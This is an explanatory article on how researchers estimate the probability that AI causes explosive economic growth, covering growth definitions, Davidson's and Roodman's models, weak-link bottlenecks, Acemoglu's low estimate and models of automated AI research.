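# Estimating the Probability That AI Causes Explosive Economic Growth

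## Deciding what counts as explosive growth

Explosive economic growth is a hypothetical acceleration of world economic growth to about ten times its present rate. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence able to do most human work could cause it, and a few have published a probability that this will happen before 2100. Most economists' long-run forecasts give it almost no chance. A probability of, say, one in four means little until the forecaster specifies which economy must grow, how fast, for how long and by what date. Published estimates differ on all of these points.

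### Growth rates and the historical record

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of all the world's economies in a year. Tom Davidson wrote two studies of its future while he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The shorter one, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), describes two ways to calculate GWP. One multiplies the world's population by average income per person, and the other adds up the value of all the goods and services people bought. The two totals agree, roughly speaking, because money spent on a product becomes somebody's income.

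Economists measure growth in real terms, which means that they strip out the rise in prices first. An economy that grows at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, and small differences in the rate compound into very different worlds:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
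| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Davidson defines explosive growth as 30% a year. He illustrates that pace with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Income per person in the richest and most technically advanced countries has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up, but growth in total world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Davidson's longer study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), uses data from his colleague David Roodman, in which annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took thousands of years and the second took about five hundred. Extending this pattern gives 30% growth within decades.

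Both facts can be true, since they describe different quantities over different periods. World output also rises when population grows and when poor countries catch up with rich ones, and neither shows up in frontier income. The evidence for the distant past is also weaker, because no economic accounts exist from 5000 BCE. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between then and 1500. He relies mainly on the recent record to forecast the near future and gives the long record more weight for later dates.

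### Three numbers that answer different questions

Davidson assigns at least a 10% probability to explosive growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review written largely at the research group Epoch AI, give about even odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of the century. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, whose median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050.

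Read literally, these three estimates are compatible, and one person could hold them all, even though they look like a low, a high and a dismissive answer to the same question. "At least 10%" does not exclude 50%. A median of 2.5% growth for the United States in the late 2040s leaves half of the probability above 2.5% and does not cover the second half of the century. Most of the surveyed economists probably do disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu, but the headline numbers alone are not enough to establish that.

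### Threshold, region, window and deadline

No large economy has come near 30% annual growth, so a 30% threshold would exclude ordinary good fortune. A lower threshold could include growth with more familiar causes. Chinese output grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, according to Davidson, largely because China was adopting methods that richer countries already had. If a single country could meet the test, a 10% threshold would therefore count China's better years, which owed nothing to advanced AI.

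The choice of region matters as much as the choice of threshold. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output. If AI immediately raised its growth to 30% a year while the rest of the world kept growing at 3%, a test that requires 30% growth in any one country would be met in the first year, but world growth that year would be only 9.8%. World growth would pass 10% in the second year and reach 20% in the eighth as the US share of output rose, but it would never quite reach 30% because the rest of the world would still be growing more slowly. A forecaster certain of this future should answer 100% to "will a major economy grow by 30%?" and 0% to "will the world economy grow by more than 30%?".

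A single country can push world growth past 30% only if its own growth is well above 30% or other countries follow it. This qualifies Davidson's argument, which expects many obstacles to fast growth to be overcome because only one country would need to remove them.

Definitions also differ in how long growth must last. Erdil and Besiroglu require one year. Karger and colleagues asked for an annualised rate over five years, meaning the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total growth. If the United States grew by 2.5% for four years and by 30% in the fifth, the five-year figure would be 7.5%. Averaging over a longer period hides a short burst of growth even more. Davidson reviews an earlier survey, published by Christensen in 2018, in which experts forecast average growth of income per person to 2100. Their combined 90th percentile was about 3.5% a year. Seventy-five years at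 2% followed by five years at 30% would average 3.6%. An explosion in the last years of the century would therefore barely stand out in such a forecast, so the survey is weaker evidence against late explosive growth than it first appears.

The deadline has a more obvious effect on the probability. Ajeya Cotra, another colleague of Davidson's, estimated a probability of about 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2050 and about 80% that it would arrive by 2100.

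"Transformative AI" usually means AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, but Cotra used the phrase for AI that drives GWP to grow by roughly 20–30% a year. Under her definition, a probability of transformative AI is already close to a probability of explosive growth. Other authors leave growth out of the definition. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) presents expert forecasts for five scenarios of such AI, but its design supports no conclusion about economic impact. Multiplying the chance of transformative AI from one source by the chance of explosive growth from another may therefore count the same uncertainty twice or combine incompatible definitions.

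### Conditions, collapses and causes

A person's forecast can change substantially when it is conditional, meaning that it assumes some other event happens first. Davidson gives explosive growth a probability of more than one in three if human-level AI arrives, and at least one in ten overall, because such AI may not arrive in time. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues raised their median forecast for the late 2040s from 2.5% to 3.5% when asked to assume very rapid AI progress by 2030.

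Readers easily mistake a conditional probability for an unconditional one, or the reverse. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth "if AI capable of broadly substituting for human labor is developed". In their review, however, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that the automation and the growth will both happen. If the probability of both is one half, the probability of growth given the automation must be higher, unless the automation is certain. If one half were instead the conditional probability, a reader who thought such AI 60% likely would put the probability of both at 30%.

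Unstated conditions explain part of the spread in forecasts across the wider literature. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares published scenarios ranging from a gain of a few per cent in GDP over a decade to growth that keeps accelerating. It attributes most of the difference to assumptions about the technology. The high scenarios assume that AI will match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, while the low ones consider only what models of about GPT-4's generation could do. A low estimate of this kind is therefore conditional on that level of capability, even if the condition is unstated. It also describes a change in the level of output, so it must be converted to an annual rate to compare it with growth forecasts. A gain of 3% spread over ten years adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

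Growth can also be very fast during a recovery. If a war or a pandemic cut world output from 100 to 60 and it then climbed back to 80 within a year, growth in that year would be 33%, but the world would still be poorer than before the drop. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such cases by requiring that output exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which in this example means passing 130.

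Forecasts also need a rule for catastrophes with no recovery. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% for any percentile at which they believed human economic activity would have ceased. Such an outcome counts as a "no" on explosive growth. Somebody who expects AI to destroy humanity in the 2040s should therefore report a low probability of explosive growth this century, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster expects AI to cause little disruption.

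The claim that AI *causes* explosive growth is narrower than the claim that such growth will occur. Davidson notes that other technologies, such as artificial wombs and genetic engineering, could in principle set off similar dynamics by making the population grow with output again. Output statistics alone can't show which technology caused the growth. In practice, most forecasters ask about growth from any source and assume that AI is the only serious candidate this century.

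### What measured output can miss

All of these choices presuppose that statisticians can measure output while the economy changes very quickly. They have trouble enough at 3%.

Price indices are one reason growth is hard to measure. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by an index that tracks the price of the same goods from year to year. Suppose a lawyer's written opinion cost $2,000 last year and an AI system now produces an equally good one for $2. If statisticians treat the two as the same service, they record a thousandfold fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat the AI version as a separate product, they see the client's spending on legal work fall from $2,000 to almost nothing, and the legal sector seems to have shrunk. Both treatments are defensible, and the choice could change measured growth a lot if it recurred across many trades.

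A new good has no price in the year before it exists, and statisticians add it to the price index some time after launch, often when the steepest fall in its price is over. In Davidson's example, the first commercial mobile phone cost about $10,000 in 1983 and offered half an hour of talk. An index that added mobile phones only once they were common would miss most of the improvement on that first model. The omission is more complete for free goods. When people pay nothing for a search engine or a chatbot, national accounts include the advertising or subscriptions that finance it, but none of the extra value that users get.

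Erdil and Besiroglu try to deal with this by defining output as what statistical agencies would report under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and prices sampled often enough. This protects forecasters from being judged wrong merely because the statistics got worse. But it also lets anyone whose prediction of explosive growth failed claim that proper measurement would have shown it.

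Even accurately measured GDP may grow slowly while AI advances quickly, because spending moves towards whatever stays scarce. Farming once made up a very large share of output. Machines then made it far more productive, people in rich countries had enough to eat, food became cheap, and farming's share shrank. As Davidson points out, further gains in farming now hardly affect total growth. The same could happen to whatever AI does well. If everything else grows by 3% a year, a sector with a tenth of all spending would have to grow by more than 270% a year to lift total growth to 30%, and its share would tend to fall as its products became cheaper. AI could therefore transform that sector while GDP barely changed. Whether GDP is the right measure depends on the question, since it is a reasonable guide to tax revenue but a poor one to how fast AI is changing scientific research or weapons.

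Some respondents to the Karger survey who forecast high growth suggested that US GDP might cease to be a relevant indicator, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. Some wondered whether output in space would count, and others whether the United States would still exist. In his review of Davidson's report, the economist Anton Korinek raised the possibility that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy that trades with it does not. Whether that would count as explosive growth depends on how much of the virtual economy statisticians include in GDP.

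Fast measured growth is also not necessarily good. O'Neill and colleagues belong to a school of thought that rejects GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries, partly because economic activity remains closely tied to energy and material use, and they think explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Davidson, too, declines to call it good in itself. The probability of explosive growth indicates how large and sudden a change might be, but not whether it would make people better off.

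### Writing a question that somebody can score

A forecast can be used to judge the forecaster only if people can later agree whether it came true. Karger and colleagues do more than most to ensure this. They name the data series they will use to settle each question (for growth, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's real GDP figures), give the formula for the annualised rate, and fix the start and end dates. A careful author would also say which release of the data counts, because agencies revise their figures for years afterwards.

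World output is harder to measure. No single statistical office produces the figure, and the growth rate depends on whether countries' outputs are combined using market exchange rates or what money buys locally. A scorable version of the one-in-four claim might give a 25% probability that, in at least one calendar year up to 2100, real GWP exceeds its highest earlier annual value by more than 30%. It would name the body whose figures are used and state the weighting, include growth from any cause, and count a permanent collapse as "no". But nearly everyone who answers will die before the question closes, so forecasters also need questions with nearer dates.

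Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check. Karger and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked how likely an expert panel at the end of 2030 would be to pick each description as the best match. The panel will pick at most one, so forecasts that assumed either of the other two can never be proved right or wrong.

An elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities or quantities. The one in the Karger survey took respondents eight hours on average and included background material, historical data and checks for inconsistent answers. The organisers also flagged forecasts of annual GDP growth below −2% or above 30% as possible typing errors, which experts could then correct or keep. The 30% limit is the same as Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

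Respondents mostly answered in quantiles, which are values that the forecaster thinks the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is what the Forecasting Research Institute calls an 80% credible interval. For US growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress, the economists' interval ran from 1% to 7%. This leaves up to a 10% chance of growth above 7%, but does not show how far above. Similarly, no expert in Christensen's survey put the 90th percentile above 6%, which still allows a 9% chance of something far more extreme. The organisers never asked the experts about that possibility, but Davidson thinks it unlikely that they had it in mind, since their answers fitted a bell curve on which 30% growth has a probability far below 1%.

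Readers also cannot tell from the numbers alone how forecasters reached them. A 10th percentile for next year's growth rests on decades of comparable years, while a 90th percentile for 2050 may rest on a choice between theories that no existing data can settle. Economists speak of deep uncertainty when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs, and this seems to be true of growth over a century. Besides his probability of explosive growth, Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that the world economy will be growing so slowly by 2100 that it takes about fifty years to double. He based both probabilities on the same historical record, and they differ mostly in the growth model applied to it.

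## Working out what growth models imply

A growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to the inputs that produce it. The same equations can generate explosive growth, steady growth or stagnation, depending largely on which inputs people can increase by spending more money and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Capital, labour and ideas

One standard model has three inputs: capital K (machines, buildings and computers), labour L, and technology A, which stands for the stock of useful ideas. Output Y is

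Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

An extra 1% of capital raises output by 0.3%, and an extra 1% of labour raises it by 0.7%. The exponents add up to one because a firm that builds an exact copy of its factory, and hires as many equally skilled workers to run it, should double its output, since it can use the same designs in both factories. Davidson takes this point from the economist Paul Romer. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, which only one factory can use at a time. Doubling capital, labour and technology together would therefore quadruple output.

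A second equation describes where ideas come from. Erdil and Besiroglu use this form:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^φ

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if doubling research effort doubles the rate of discovery, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/φ times that rate. This ratio, r, is the returns to research. For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu use a value of about 0.32, from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

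Steady growth in research effort produces steady growth in income. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 1.3% and output per person by 1.8%, close to the 2% a year of the past 150 years. Output grows faster than technology because a more productive economy also builds up more capital. If research effort stopped growing, technology would still improve, but more slowly each decade. With λ at 1, technology's growth rate would halve in about 25 years.

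Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that a growing population ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a lot this century, so on this view income growth will slow too unless something makes up for the slower growth in the number of researchers. Davidson also found that most models produce exactly steady growth only if some parameter has one precise value, so constant growth is less of a natural default than the recent record suggests.

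### When money can buy every input

Now suppose money could buy more workers as readily as more machines. A 1% rise in output, spent proportionally on all inputs, would pay for 1% more capital, labour and research. The extra capital and labour would raise output by 1%, and the research would eventually raise technology by 0.32%. Output would then be about 1.32% higher, which would pay for a bigger increase in inputs the next time round, so growth would keep accelerating.

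Erdil and Besiroglu prove a general version of this. Growth accelerates when r + d is greater than 1, where d is the percentage by which output rises when every physical input that money can buy increases by 1%. With r at 0.32, d must exceed 0.68. If money can buy both capital and labour, d is 1, the sum is 1.32, and growth accelerates. If it can buy capital but not labour, d is 0.3, the sum is 0.62, and the feedback dies away.

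Davidson uses this difference to explain why growth accelerated for so long and then stopped accelerating. When food was scarce, extra output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, families in developed countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output raised incomes but no longer increased the supply of labour.

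Some evidence supports the older half of this story. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from each other for thousands of years, and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But five is a small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

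Many economists instead describe the industrial revolution as a one-off change in how economies work, with no general tendency for growth to accelerate before or after it. If they are right, another such change is still possible, but there is much less reason to expect one by a particular date.

### One parameter and the date of explosion

A single equation can summarise the acceleration. Let g be the growth rate of output, and suppose that every 1% increase in output raises g by b%. Then g changes over time according to

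dg/dt = b × g²

This means 1/g falls by b each year. At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3, and at 30% growth it is 3.3, so growth takes 30/b years to rise from 3% to 30%.

| b | Years from 3% to 30% growth | Date, starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2056 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 2086 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 2101 |
| 0.25 | 120 | 2146 |
| 0 | never | never |

Nobody can measure b precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.25, and that difference alone determines whether explosive growth arrives this century. The acceleration also comes late. With b at 0.5, growth is still only 5.5% after thirty years and 12% after fifty, then rises to 30% in the last ten years. A forecaster who waited for clear signs in the data would have little time left before growth became explosive.

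The equation failed badly in the twentieth century. World growth first passed 3% shortly after 1900, so with b at 0.5 the equation implies that growth should have reached 30% in the 1960s. The change in birth rates explains this failure, but it also means that extending the old trend requires a reason to think the old feedback has returned.

Erdil and Besiroglu's proof also implies that b is roughly 0.24 in an economy where AI can do all the work, using their figure for r and assuming no duplicated research. With that value alone, growth would take more than 120 years to rise from 3% to 30%, so their case for explosive growth this century depends heavily on a jump in growth when AI first replaces labour. If the jump took growth to 10%, reaching 30% would take only about 28 more years.

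### Roodman's extrapolation

David Roodman fitted a curve of this accelerating kind to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. Extended into the future, the curve reaches infinity in 2047. Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must stop working by then, but growth could still pass 30% first.

Roodman also added random shocks to the equation, which produced a range of possible histories instead of a single path. Growth in his model depends on the output already achieved, so a run of good luck speeds up later growth and a disaster delays it. According to Davidson, the model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

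That range covers random variation within the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong, and there are signs that it is. World growth since 1960 has been slower than the model predicts, as one would expect after the fall in birth rates. Growth around the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts, which suggests a more abrupt cause than a smooth feedback.

The evidence for the distant past is also too weak to show whether growth rose gradually or stayed flat and then jumped. Growth does seem to have kept rising from 1500 to 1900, but a single slow transition would produce the same pattern. Roodman's dates are best read as what would follow if the pre-1880 feedback operated again and the gradual account of history were right. They give little indication of how likely either condition is.

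### AI as labour that money can buy

AI that could do any job would restore the feedback, since firms could spend their output on more AI workers. Davidson illustrates this with imaginary robots that do everything a human worker can do at lower cost. When these robots are added to the standard models, including those in which technology improves at a fixed rate, most of the models predict accelerating growth for plausible parameter values. Some models predict acceleration under weaker assumptions. It is often enough that capital can easily replace labour, even if each replacement takes a lot of machinery.

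Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how large the initial jump might be. To be cautious, they hold technology constant and let the economy grow only by building more machines and more digital workers. With a saving rate s and a cost c in dollars for each digital worker, growth is roughly

g = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7

The value of c comes from the cost of computing. One estimate is that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and hardware and electricity for that much computing cost about $15,000 when the paper was written. At this price, growth reaches 30% if the economy saves a fifth of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a rich country.

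The result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If it takes 10^16 operations a second, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its output. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then be unlikely at current prices, but they expect the cost of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would cut it tenfold in a little over eight years. The required saving rate would also be higher if computers wore out quickly. If 30% of them needed replacing each year, it would double from 20% to 40%, a rate that some East Asian countries have reached.

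The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of enormous demand on the price of chips. By the same estimate of the brain's computing power, all the world's computers could have run at most about 100 million digital workers at the time. The calculation also assumes that an economy can absorb far more work without better products. When a population doubles, the new people want what the existing people already have. Digital workers have no such needs, so each human would have to consume more to absorb their output. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection partly convincing, but point out that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest would require a huge increase in output but no new inventions.

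### Weak links

All of this becomes much less certain if AI can do most tasks but not all. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which models output as a combination of many tasks. How much a missing task limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output.

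Suppose that half of all tasks are open to automation, the other half need people, and σ is one half. Write a for the amount of automated work and h for the amount of human work. Output is then

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/a + 0.5/h)

With a and h both at 1, output is 1. If AI makes the automated half of the work unlimited and free, the term 0.5/a falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, h doubles as well and output becomes 4. In either case, nearly all spending goes to the half done by humans, and improving the AI further adds nothing to output.

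The same formula gives much larger gains as the human share shrinks. The last column of the table below shows the longest time the gain with workers moving could take and still average 30% growth a year.

| Tasks that still need people | Gain if workers stay put | Gain if workers move | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 5 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 16-fold | 11 |
| 10% | 10-fold | 100-fold | 18 |
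| 5% | 20-fold | 400-fold | 23 |

Erdil and Besiroglu use this to argue that growth could be explosive even if permanent bottlenecks eventually stopped it from accelerating, because a hundredfold rise in output within about a decade would take growth past the 30% threshold. A review of US studies found values of σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but those studies measured substitution between capital and labour as a whole, and substitution between individual tasks could be harder. The formula also assumes unlimited automated work. If AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

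The timing of the gain matters as much as its size. If σ is one half, and AI takes over another 1% of the original tasks each year at almost no cost while the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, this adds 2% a year to growth at the start and 4% when half the tasks remain. The addition passes 30% only when about 8% of the tasks remain, after more than ninety years. An economy could therefore automate most of its work long before growth became explosive, and growth may never become explosive if the last few per cent of tasks can't be automated.

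Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to quantify the delay, using US data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth so far. Machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers doing the same kind of task, so automating a task moves it from a slow-improving input to a fast-improving one. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

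Their projections vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper as projecting a 4% rise in output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. Spread over fourteen years, the 4% comes to less than 0.3 percentage points a year. But in the paper's fastest scenario, growth is 13% in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner. A model with weak links can thus produce either a barely visible effect or growth somewhat faster than the roughly 10% a year that China sustained while catching up.

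### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) contains one of the best-known low estimates. He uses the standard economic result that when some tasks become cheaper, productivity rises by roughly their share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

Acemoglu started from a study finding that AI could affect about 20% of US work tasks. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested that AI cuts labour costs by about 27%, which lowers total costs by around 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

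The arithmetic is sound, but the low result follows almost entirely from the inputs. Even if those tasks became free, the same rule would give a gain of only about 5%. The calculation leaves out AI systems that do research and digital workers that firms can copy, and it assumes AI with roughly the abilities of 2023 tools. It is a reasonable estimate of what such tools would do in ten years. It is of little use for estimating the effects of AI that does nearly all work, which Acemoglu did not design it to cover.

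### Erdil and Besiroglu's replies to objections

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections and, assuming AI can replace most human labour, estimate a range for the probability that each would prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The rewards for allowing it are huge, and falling costs make bans harder to enforce | 10–33% |
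| Land, energy or other inputs run short | The world uses only a small part of what is available | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks are worth the most, so growth surges near the end | 10–33% |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | This matters only if it leaves a large share of tasks to people | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Agencies would adapt, and their past errors were small | 10–33% |
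| Research is harder than expected | More digital workers could be enough without new ideas | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | This covers too few tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | The limits are very far away | 1–10% |

The reply about regulation relies on the example of Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the ban, and Parliament eventually repealed it. The example shows how hard it is for one country to keep a technology from others. It is weaker evidence about whether a country could limit the use of AI within its own borders, for instance in hospitals or courts, and rules of that kind would create the bottlenecks that matter most.

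Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million habitable square kilometres. If land use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would fill the rest in about sixteen years. So limited land need not prevent a burst of explosive growth, but it could end one quickly unless people learned to use space more efficiently.

The objection about slow automation depends on how long full automation takes. If it eventually multiplied output by 10,000 and the gain were spread evenly over eighty years, output would grow about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think thirty or forty years is the longest plausible delay between AI's first large effects and full automation. Over forty years, average growth would be 26%, still under the threshold, though uneven progress would probably push some years above it. They admit that tasks requiring a body, such as general household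 or building work, might take longer.

### Models of automated AI research

Several papers from 2026 look at a smaller feedback loop, in which AI improves the software that runs AI. This loop could begin well before machines do all the work in the economy. If the number of computers stays fixed, better ideas are the only input that grows, so d is zero and the condition r + d > 1 becomes r > 1. The economy-wide value of r, 0.32, is far below that. For AI research alone, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed the research, fully automating it would make AI progress ten times faster within about eighteen months.

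These estimates of r compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. The comparison could mislead once AI systems do the research, as Epoch AI warns in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the number of these systems does not help much if each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before.

Not every model requires full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up two effects of a 1% improvement in algorithms: the change in how hard the next improvement is to find, and the gain in AI's ability to assist research. If together these raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates without extra people or computers. At exactly 1%, growth is steady, and below that it fades. To reach the 1% threshold in their rough calibration,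 each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A recent estimate is about 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might rapidly get better at solving the optimisation problems involved in improving AI, but hardly better at running a hospital or a building site. AI progress would then accelerate while GWP growth changed little.

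*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the weak-link argument to research itself. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over new research tasks fast enough and to do its existing tasks with less and less computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only takes on more tasks, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more work. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1.

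Tadepalli estimates these returns at 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60–8.22 and 0.45–2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, progress accelerated without limit in 49% of cases. That figure is for AI progress with fixed computing power, not world output, so it measures something different from Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds, although the numbers are similar. Among the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency, none accelerated without limit, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ tenfold.

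In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth explodes when these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single effect is strong enough alone. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that growth still explodes despite bottlenecks, as long as automation keeps spreading fast enough. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, and Jones and Tonetti expect automation to spread slowly.

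Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself, at about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Hardware therefore makes acceleration more likely, but producing more chips depends on building factories and power stations, which takes longer than improving code.

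Even a successful loop would have limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that speeds up while AI shortens the time between generations of systems. That time cannot fall to zero, so progress eventually settles at a very fast but constant rate, until it approaches a ceiling on what the technology can do. Economic growth could still be explosive if it reached 30% before such limits took hold, but the slowest step may be building a factory, getting a licence or doing a task that only people can do.

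## Turning models into a probability

A growth model shows what would happen if its assumptions held. To get a probability from it, someone has to judge how likely those assumptions are and how much to trust the model compared with other models.

### Choosing weights for rival models

Many economists forecast long-run growth with a statistical method that treats growth in income per person as a constant long-run rate plus temporary deviations, and estimates both from data since 1900. In two such studies that Davidson reviews, the forecast for average growth to 2100 was about 2% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. An average of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations away, so the method gives explosive growth a probability of practically zero. But because the method assumes that the long-run rate is constant, it would forecast steady growth even from data in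 which growth was clearly speeding up.

Roodman's curve, which builds in acceleration, gives at least a 90% probability of explosive growth by 2100. Davidson built a third model to correct Roodman's. He divided history into periods in which world output rose by 60%, and measured how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. The model starts from recent growth and repeatedly applies one of those changes, drawn at random with more weight on recent ones. It gives a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2093 and a 15% chance that it never happens. When Davidson used only data from 1800 onwards, the median date moved to 2302.

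Suppose two forecasters accept all three calculations and round the results to 0%, 90% and 50%. One weights the models equally and gets 47%. The other gives the steady-growth model 80% of the weight and the other two 10% each, and gets 14%. Their estimates differ only because they chose different weights, and no model determines what the weights should be.

### Davidson's three stories

Davidson sorts the evidence into three stories. In the standard story, income in the richest countries keeps growing at about 2% a year, or its growth slows as population growth falls. In the explosive growth story, the long acceleration of growth resumes. In the ignorance story, nobody understands growth well enough to trust either forecast, so neither outcome should be given a probability close to zero.

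The economist Robin Hanson's work illustrates the ignorance story. Hanson described economic history as periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate, such as those that came with farming and then industry. He used the size and spacing of past jumps to tentatively predict another by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or faster. Davidson thinks there have been too few jumps to predict the next one. But anyone who accepts Hanson's history and still rules out explosive growth needs a reason to think the jumps have stopped.

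The ignorance story rules out extreme probabilities but doesn't narrow the range between them. Davidson gives it some weight, but more to the theory that feedback between output, population and ideas drove the long acceleration of growth. On that theory, explosive growth this century depends mainly on whether AI can restore the feedback.

He then considers the objections. He gives little weight to the one that 30% growth is far outside the historical range, because the same argument would once have ruled out 3%.

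Davidson takes the lack of early signs more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests on US data up to 2014 to see whether information technology was pushing the economy towards explosive growth. Five suggested that it was not, and the other two suggested movement so slow that growth would explode only around 2100. Because of this, Davidson lowered his probability for the years before 2040 but hardly changed it for 2050–2100. He is also partly persuaded that essential tasks might be hard to automate, or that regulation, slow experiments or shortages of materials might hold growth back. He admits he spent very little time on these last obstacles, although they could decide the outcome.

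He weighs these objections without a formula and puts the probability of explosive growth given human-level AI at more than one in three. He multiplies this by a probability of more than 30% that such AI arrives in time, which gives more than 10%. Both inputs are lower limits, so 10% is not his best guess.

### Two forecasts of human-level AI

Davidson cites two estimates of the probability that AI arrives by 2100. Cotra's is 80%. She started from estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, then worked out when developing such AI would become affordable. Davidson's own earlier estimate is about 20%.

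The lower figure comes from a method in his separate 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since heard only how much research took place each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then estimates what probability this person should give to AGI being built in the coming years.

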